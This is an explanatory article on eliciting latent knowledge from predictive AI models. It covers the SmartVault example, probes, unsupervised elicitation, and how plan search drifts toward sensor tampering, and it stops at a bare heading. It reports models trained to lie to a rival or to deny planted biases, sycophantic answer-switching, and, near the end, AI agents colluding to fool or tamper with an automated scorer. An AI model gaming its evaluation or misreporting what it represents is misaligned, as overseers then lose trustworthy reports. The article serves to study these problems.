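# Using predictive AI models safely while their latent knowledge cannot be reliably elicited

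## What latent knowledge is, and why a model's reports can diverge from it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of getting a model to report what it represents about the world, even where humans cannot check the report. The problem arises with predictors, which are models trained to output some observations given others, such as the next frames of a video given the earlier frames, or the next word of a text given the words before it. Good predictions often depend on facts that the output never states. For example, a model that forecasts the level of a river needs some internal representation of the snow upstream, even though it outputs only a height in metres. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a model represents and uses internally, whether or not its outputs state it.

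A predictor always learns about the world through a camera, in the broad sense of any process, physical or not, that turns the state of the world into training data. A river gauge is a camera, and so is the collection of web pages that supplies a language model's training text. The predictor learns to forecast the camera's data. This is usually as good as forecasting the world, and ELK concerns the cases where it isn't.

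### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with a vast number of sensors and actuators (such as locks, doors and traps). No human can work out how to run all the actuators, so an AI system does it. Given recent footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, a predictor generates the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People watch the predicted videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure tries action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video scores well.

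This is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions for it to work. But consider two sequences of actions. In one, a trap stops the thief. In the other, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one (the photograph comes from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog's plain-language account of the problem). Both predicted videos end with a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate them the same. Taping up the photograph is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. A search over plans may well find such sequences, since the score doesn't rule them out.

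The predictor's computation must differ between the two sequences. To forecast correctly that the picture will stay calm while a thief empties the pedestal, the predictor must somehow represent that a photograph now fills the lens. Otherwise it would forecast footage of a theft. The fact that would change everyone's rating is therefore somewhere in the computation, and it is ordinary and easy to put into words.

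More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find plans that defeat any given set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in a bad position. The researchers would rather ask the predictor about the diamond directly.

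### Two networks and two reporters

To answer questions, the predictor needs a reporter, which is a part of the model or an added model trained to answer from the predictor's internal state. In the SmartVault, the reporter is a second output on the same neural network, so it can use everything the predictor has already computed. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens and easily spot any tampering. People answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers then hope that the reporter will keep answering correctly in cases that people cannot follow.

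To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor has a simple inner structure, a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. Given the values of some variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The predictor starts with the first part of the video and the sequence of actions, computes probabilities for everything else in its net, which might include the position of an object or the voltage on a wire, and reads off the second part of the video. If the video will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere among those probabilities.

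The people who label the training cases have their own net, with variables like "where the diamond is". They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the values of the other variables, and use the relevant ones to answer each question.

A reporter could connect these two nets in the way its designers intend. For example, the predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human net's variable for the diamond takes values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The reporter could find the point that holds the diamond and set the human variable to match. Christiano and colleagues use the name "direct translator" for a reporter that puts what the predictor represents into human terms in this way.

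But the reporter could also ignore nearly all of the predictor's net. It could take only the two parts of the video and the actions, reason about them as a human would, and output what a human would conclude. This kind of reporter is called the human simulator.

Let *b* be the first part of the video, *a* the actions, *z* the predictor's internal state and *v* the second part of the video, which the predictor gets right. For a given question, let H(*b*, *a*, *v*) be the answer a human infers from the footage, and let T(*z*) be the translation of the predictor's state. The direct translator outputs T(*z*), and the human simulator outputs H(*b*, *a*, *v*). The training label is also H(*b*, *a*, *v*), because a human wrote it after watching the footage. In every case that people understand, H gives the true answer, and so does T if the predictor has the facts right. T and H therefore agree on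 the whole training set, so both reporters have zero error and nothing in the labels favours either one. They differ on the taped photograph, where H gives "yes" and T gives "no", but the training set leaves that case out because nobody could have labelled it correctly.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is this tidy. But they argue that if a training method fails on a tidy predictor, there is little reason to expect it to work on a messy one.

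### Fifty wrong labels

So far the labels have been perfect. Suppose instead that people label 10,000 cases "yes" or "no" for whether the diamond is still there, and that in 50 of them a thief tricks them into writing "yes" when the diamond is gone. Suppose also that the predictor represented the theft in all 50.

The direct translator answers "no" in those 50 cases. All 10,000 of its answers are correct, but only 9,950 match the labels, so it scores 99.5% in training. The human simulator answers "yes" in the same 50 cases and is wrong each time, but it scores 100% because all its answers match the labels.

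Training normally uses a graded score, which makes the penalty steeper. If each reporter puts 99% probability on its answer, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, a match adds about 0.01 and a miss about 4.6. Over the whole set, the total penalty is about 330 for the direct translator and about 101 for the human simulator. Practically all of that difference comes from the 50 cases in which the translator was right and the labellers were wrong.

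The cause of the errors matters. If all 50 errors came from a labeller seeing an empty pedestal but ticking the wrong box, a simulation of human belief would predict them no better than a translation would.

| The 10,000 labels | Translator matches label | Simulator matches label | Translator is right | Simulator is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
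| 50 errors from tricks that fooled people | 9,950 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| 50 random slips | 9,950 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Astral Codex Ten argues that a single wrong label is enough to make training favour "say what the human thinks", because only that strategy then fits every example. This holds if training selects only for a perfect fit, but training is also biased towards some solutions over others, and a bias towards the direct translator could outweigh a few bad labels. On the scoring above, one misleading label penalises the translator by about 4.6 units, so a bias of 10 units in its favour would outweigh two such labels but fall far short of outweighing fifty. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a reporter could learn to translate from only 10,000 examples, it could clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The error rate in the example is much higher,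 at 1 in 200.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce labelling errors. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is unambiguously better. AI critics could point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people can leave out the doubtful cases. People could also recheck labels that have an outsized influence on the reporter. For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues worry less about wrong labels than about a problem that remains when every label is right, which is that different reporters can fit the labels equally well.

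Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both parts of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for a model's decisions and its training reward. The fact in question has no arrow leading to the reward, because the developers cannot observe it. An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the model's internal picture of the world. The theorems cover "robustly capable" models, which do as well as possible on their training objective under any shift in circumstances. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, then in almost all environments of a certain simple kind, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that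 doesn't favor any robustly capable model over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The word "may" in the title weakens its claim somewhat. The result for perfect feedback shows that we can't be certain of avoiding the bad outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. The result also covers only feedback on behaviour, so a method that examined the model's internals could fall outside it. However, the theorems assume that humans and the model use the same variables to describe the world, which probably makes the problem easier than it really is.

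### More data, and penalties on the wrong reporter

A natural next step is to train on harder cases with trustworthy labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the result, since they know what happened. A reporter that simulates the onlookers would get some of these cases wrong, but training could instead produce one that simulates a more thorough human. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of, a reporter that checks all hundred will find it. That reporter fits every label but still fails on an attack that depends on physics no human has learned.

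AI assistants might teach human labellers the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining the predictor's knowledge to humans may take more resources than the predictor needed to learn it by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce error. (A network can predict how proteins fold without anyone being able to say why a given protein folds as it does.) If explanation takes far more, developers with fixed resources will end up with labellers who are better informed but still know less than the predictor. A reporter could then fit the training data by simulating these better-informed labellers.

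People could go further and adopt the predictor's own net, or the best net that the same amount of computing can find, but that net may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch and suspect it lies near the centre of the problem. *Natural Latents* (2025) approaches it mathematically. Two ideal reasoners can agree on every prediction while using different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one reasoner's variables are functions of the other's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. A translation exists when they hold, but training would still have to find it and select it over simulation.

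If the training data cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, a regulariser might help by adding a penalty to the training error for some feature of the simulator. The first candidate is complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a working model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping gets more complex as the predictor's net gets larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator.

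Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor in their example tracks individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of "objects" that drift about or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only has to store how people expect objects to move, so its length grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity favors the simulator.

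Another proposal penalises reporters for reading the late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond goes. The proposal fails if the thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if the theft can stay hidden. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still take it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can then answer earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty favours it.

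The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to work on the problem in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives a counterexample to each of the main families of ideas. One family proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and the camera has been hacked in the other, the human simulator must give the same answer in both because it relies on the footage, while the direct translator gives different answers.

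A reporter can get around this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices. It first works out what a human would believe after watching the footage, say a 97% chance that the diamond is there and a 3% chance that someone has taken it. It then uses the state to pick one of those possibilities at random, with those probabilities, and gives it as the answer. Its answers vary with the state, as the reward requires, but it answers "taken" about 3% of the time whether or not anyone has taken the diamond. In the labelled cases people are sure of the answer, so the reporter has only one possibility to pick and is not penalised. Picking at random adds very little work, so wherever simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, this reporter is also simpler and faster than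 one that translates.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a proposal as soon as someone describes one coherent case that defeats it, however unlikely. They thought some of the penalties were promising, especially those on computing time, and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Friedl and colleagues (2026) offer no solution. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains its aim by the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. It trains language models on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, in the hope of getting answers fit for an ideal evaluator. Finding out whether current models represent things that they fail to report requires measurement.

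### What "knows" means here

Writers on ELK often say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, but they mean this in a weaker sense than it sounds. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define this kind of knowledge, but they list signs that would make a compelling case for it. The main one is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation is part of the reason the model predicts well.

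*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a more careful account, in which an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. Without the causal condition, too many things would count as representations. A street map carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information to find their way, so the map represents streets and not ink.

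In the vault example, an experimenter could test this by finding the internal state that accompanies a photograph over the lens and changing it to what it would be with the lens clear. If the predicted video then shows a theft, the predictor was using that state to represent whether the lens was covered. The experiment doesn't depend on whether the predictor is conscious, and Yetman stays neutral on whether representations in language models amount to beliefs or knowledge in any richer sense.

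The human simulator computes the answer that matched the labels, so it isn't lying either, if lying requires an intention to deceive. The reporter's output can differ from what the predictor represents without any goal of hiding something.

A solution to ELK would therefore not guarantee true answers. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee follows a linesman's mistaken call, the decision is honest but false. A direct translator would likewise pass on the predictor's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also limit the problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They leave aside less clear ones, such as whether an object that a machine assembled from scratch counts as a strawberry.

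### Uses other than planning

The SmartVault uses its predictor's output directly to choose actions. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that this kind of planning would probably need some access to latent knowledge. But planning is only one of many uses for a predictor, and they ask whether any other use would be both safe without that access and competitive, meaning not much more expensive or less capable than the alternatives people would otherwise build.

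Hubinger and colleagues mainly have language models in mind. A language model's camera is the entire route from the world to the training text, including what people write, what reaches the internet, and what the developers' software collects and filters. Prompting the model means asking what text would follow if the prompt had appeared in that data. They call this an observation conditional, because it requests predictions given that the camera records something, rather than given that it is true. The vault's owner can ask the predictor to suppose that the camera shows a diamond. The owner would much rather have it suppose that there is a diamond, but the predictor has no input for that.

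Given an observation conditional, the predictor fills in the hidden circumstances that would best explain the observation, and those depend on what else it represents. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on Evan Hubinger's moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, and a model with that information might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. Its predictions would then describe a different world from the one the user meant to ask about.

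Adding observations to a prompt, such as a date, a web address, press coverage, or even cryptographically signed endorsements, narrows the possibilities. But all of these are things the camera recorded, and someone could have faked or mislabelled them.

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it continued with an essay explaining that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title, it continued with the introduction to a report announcing a full solution. This second output was a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem. They could not tell from reading it whether it was also the best attempt at a solution that the model could have produced.

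## How much present models know but do not report

Researchers measure whether a language model represents facts it doesn't report by comparing what they find inside the model with what it outputs. They need to know the correct answers to do this, so almost all of the evidence comes from questions that people can answer without eliciting the model's latent knowledge.

### How a probe is trained

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). To train a probe to detect whether a statement is true, for example, a researcher runs the model on a thousand or so statements, half of them false, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *x*. The probe computes 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), which lies between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged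 and adjusts the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* until the result is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high score shows that the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. It doesn't show that the model uses the information or which property the probe has found. An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading a probe can be. The prompt gives Google's open model Gemma-2-9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for telling the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. After this training, the model lied to the rival in every test conversation.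 A probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still carried the secret bit even though the first probe had misread it.

With an ally, the true bit is always the answer expected in the game, so the labels fit both a probe that detects the true bit and one that detects the expected answer. On the rival's conversations, the first probe behaved like a detector of the expected answer. A probe is a simple reporter, and it has the same problem as the reporters in the SmartVault, where the labels could not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Jayabahu's second probe avoided this problem because it had correct labels for the cases in which the model lied, and people lack those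 labels when they need ELK. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and it may simply have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without labels. They made two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and the probe gave each a probability of being true, *p* for the first and *q* for the second. The training penalty, (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)², favoured probabilities that were consistent and confident. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers filled the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same.

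Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this penalty doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, both terms of the penalty are zero if *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 where the property holds, and *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 where it doesn't. In one experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

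Probes trained with labels did better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The paper's "quirky" models make systematic errors only when the name Bob is in the prompt. The best type of probe, trained on prompts that name Alice instead, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

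Tests on more recent models haven't settled the dispute in favour of the unsupervised methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them on Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models, along with methods that train on easy labelled questions and rely on the training generalising to hard ones. No method was reliable when some other feature stood out more than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when some of the questions had no definite answer. Combining methods helped only partly. Someone using these methods in practice would have no correct labels with which to detect such a failure.

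### Facts that models store but do not state

The most direct measurement of the gap uses ordinary facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's knowledge of an answer by pairing every correct candidate with every incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct one ranks higher. The ranking can come from a probe or from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it generates a given answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The model has hidden knowledge, by the paper's definition, if the probe's ranking is clearly better than every ranking based on outputs.

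"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. A probe trained on the model's internal activations to judge whether answers were correct scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

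One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The generation probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, asking "True" or "False" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

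For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Such hidden knowledge is hard to exploit. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the sample often didn't include the right answer.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, and the output-based scores involved no such training, so some of the 40% gap may come from the probe's training on the question format.

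For larger models whose internals are not public, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated the gap from behaviour alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. A fact counts as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counts as known if the model usually answers correctly on each of four questions, two of which run in the reverse direction. (A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not be able to say which band played its first gig there.)

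Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% when allowed to reason first. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The pattern of failures suggests that the gap is also partly real. Most of the models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse on them in multiple-choice form.

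Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. This could apply to the 7.2% in *Inside-Out*, since all 1,000 attempts used the same wording of the question.

A very small hint can be enough to get a model to report what it knows. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer. On answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors in English. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the hint corrected didn't shrink. Because the hint gives away part of the answer, Sok and colleagues separated recognition from guessing by comparing correct first tokens with incorrect ones of the same answer type and prior probability. The models continued the correct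 ones more confidently. The hint comes from the answer key, so this method can measure the gap between what models know and what they report, but can't close it.

Training can close some of the gap between what models know and what they report. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) can make a model reliably produce facts that it previously produced only rarely. This works only if the model sometimes produces the correct answer and a grader can recognise it.

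### When training favours a false answer

Most of these cases are failures of recall. They show that a model can contain more than it states, but ELK is mainly concerned with false reports that training favours. Chinese developers' open models are a natural example, because their training suppresses accurate answers on politically sensitive subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions on such subjects to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, but sometimes answered correctly, so they had the facts.

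Three methods most reliably increased the number of truthful answers: removing the formatting that marks a text as a conversation with an assistant, so that the model just continued a document; putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt; and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on honest answers about unrelated subjects. None of them removed every falsehood. Detecting the falsehoods was easier. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model, and probes trained on unrelated true and false statements had similar accuracy.

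Probes do not always work well on data unlike their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data, and finds that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on conversations.

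One of the failures is especially relevant to ELK because it involves sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which is about as close as an ordinary chatbot comes to reporting what a human believes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which Llama-3.3-70B answered a science question one way, then switched to a different answer when a user who claimed expertise preferred it. Probes each trained on one kind of plain truth scored above 0.95 on that kind but about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers, which is close to guessing.

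A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together, with examples of sycophancy included, did well on each. So the activations do contain a common signal, but the researchers needed examples of sycophancy to find it. The model may not use this signal. When they pushed the activations along the common direction, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

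### Stated and inferred belief

Some recent evidence suggests the opposite, at least for the most capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's decisions fit its stated beliefs about a situation. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to ask how likely something was and others to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

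They then assigned each case a single number *z* between 0 and 1 to represent the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they modeled the log-odds of "yes" as α + β × (the log-odds of *z*), where α and β are constants fitted for that prompt and β is positive. If a model's answers are coherent, a value of *z* inferred from some of them will predict the others, whereas no single value will fit incoherent answers.

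For the strongest models, *z* predicted the answers well. The probability these models stated when asked directly predicted their answers over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all their other answers. For weaker models, the stated probability predicted the answers less well, and the answers were less coherent.

This is good evidence against the idea that capable models routinely state one probability and act on another. But Smolin and Wilder infer the belief from behaviour and do not examine the models' internals. A fact the model represents would not show up in *z* if it affected none of the 16 answers. A model that simulated human judgement in all 16 answers would also look coherent. The result is therefore compatible with the gaps that Gekhman and colleagues found with probes.

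### Training models to give better reports

Developers could train the model to describe what it has done, instead of reading its activations with a probe. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be switched on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user. Then it is switched on, and the model reviews its own answer, ending the review with "pass" or "fail".

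The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows a set of invented biases, such as mentioning countries' populations for no reason, and that was trained to deny it. The reviewer had to flag the answers that showed one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The biased model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
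| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The biased model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama had no access to the biased model's internals, so its 72.2% shows how well a reviewer can do from visible clues alone. The adapter did much better, and its reviews often named the particular bias, even though its training included none of these biases.

The adapter's training labels came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had more information than an ordinary reviewer would. It compared answers to the same task under two prompts, one neutral and one designed to encourage misbehaviour, and was told which was which. The adapter could still have learned to guess what Claude would write. Dietz and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, by swapping the two prompts after the answers had been written. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage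 points when the model was trained and tested on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it was trained and tested on another model's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, but call the estimate approximate. The method was also poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them, perhaps because the model doesn't represent them as false.

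This test comes closer to ELK than most, because a person who saw only the answers could not know about the biases. But the developers who planted the biases could have labelled every case, and the biases are easy to put into words.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which tells the model how good each piece of feedback is, has had two small tests. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B trained on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant. When then asked for unbiased writing, it gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions and 82.0% before any training on these articles. In the second test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and its training partly rewarded agreement with wrong answers. Descriptions of the feedback cut the average rate of false agreement from 47.9% to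 21.6%, but the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. People could easily have labeled the sums correctly, and could also have judged the articles.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task that people actually do poorly, gender prediction, on which human labels were only 60% accurate. Its method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict from one another. On this task, the method drew out more of the models' ability than prompting with the human labels did. The researchers could check the results because the correct answers were on record. The method did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentioning the sun.

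### What would count as a solution

Mallen and colleagues state that a useful method must give reliable answers when neither human experts nor the model's outputs can be trusted. They explain that nobody has tested this directly because, if experts can't answer a question, there is nothing to check the method's answers against.

A common workaround is to train a reporter using only labels that non-experts could provide, then test it on questions that experts can answer. This would rule out any method that fails. A pass would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a reporter that had learned to simulate the experts would also pass.

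A solution would therefore need, in addition to good test scores, a reason to expect that training produces a direct translator even where all the available labels fit a simulator equally well. None of the methods above provides one. They have succeeded on facts that people already have words for, and the probes that worked on deliberate falsehoods often had labelled examples of them.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's outputs or the human labellers, as long as its errors fall on different questions. For example, if a probe and a model's stated answers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But if both have learned to follow human opinion, they will both be wrong on the questions that fool people, and comparing them will not reveal those errors.

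## Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

Nobody can yet reliably read a predictor's latent knowledge, so its safety depends on how people use it. The SmartVault example illustrates the use that most needs this knowledge, which is carrying out the plan whose predicted footage looks best, regardless of what the footage leaves out.

### How search finds tampering

Selecting plans by their scores is enough to produce tampering, even if no part of the system intends it. This can happen even when the generator proposes plans at random, the predictor forecasts footage accurately, and the scoring model copies people's ratings faithfully.

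Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera, and that these plans look best. They look best because a trap sometimes fails, so an accurate forecast for it includes some chance of an empty pedestal, whereas a photograph over the lens looks the same whatever the thief does. The search therefore picks a tampering plan whenever it finds one. If it draws *n* plans independently, the chance that it picks a tampering plan is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

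| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a tampered plan |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A developer who ran 50 trials, each searching over 100 plans, would more likely than not get no tampering. If each search covered 100,000 plans, the same system would tamper almost every time.

A search can pick a plan that tampers even if that plan only ties with plans that really work. The chance of this depends on how common each kind is. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 really protects the diamond and 1 in 10,000 tampers. A large search that picks at random among the top-scoring plans will then pick one that tampers about 1 time in 11. If the thieves are more skilful and only 1 plan in a million works, it will do so about 99% of the time. Tampering is therefore most likely on hard problems, which are the ones people most want a search to solve.

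### Planning with learned world models

Some robots already plan this way. Their predictor is a world model, which the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines as a model that predicts how the relevant parts of the world will change, usually given observations and a robot's actions. A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, predicts the result of each, keeps the best few, samples a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. *LaLa-World* (2026) uses CEM on six sets of simulated control tasks and one set from a real robot, and scores each sequence by how close its last predicted state comes to the goal. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that this kind of planning needs a model that ranks candidate actions accurately.

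Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a longer search affects the ranking. They used world models released by other researchers and ran the search's current plan in a simulator after each round. In one task, the plan had to get from one room to another through a door. Each round sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. The share of problems solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving.

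Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8%. They could not reliably detect the bad plans from the predictions. On the two tasks where they tried, the best score computed from the predictions reached an AUROC of only 0.56 and 0.63, because the search had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked right.

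These failures differ from the SmartVault's because the predictions were wrong. The world model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall. In the SmartVault, the model predicts the footage correctly, but the footage misleads people.

The difference affects which repairs work. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer which actions would produce the predicted states, and made the search penalise plans whose actions differed from these. This raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76%. The penalty wouldn't catch the plan to tape a photograph over the lens, because that plan really does lead to the footage that the predictor forecasts.

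AI agents have also interfered with their own scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI that worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. Unlike the vault's search, these agents reasoned explicitly about tampering. But many of them had accidentally received tasks with no solution, and when no plan solves the task, tampering is the only way to get a high score.

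### More sensors

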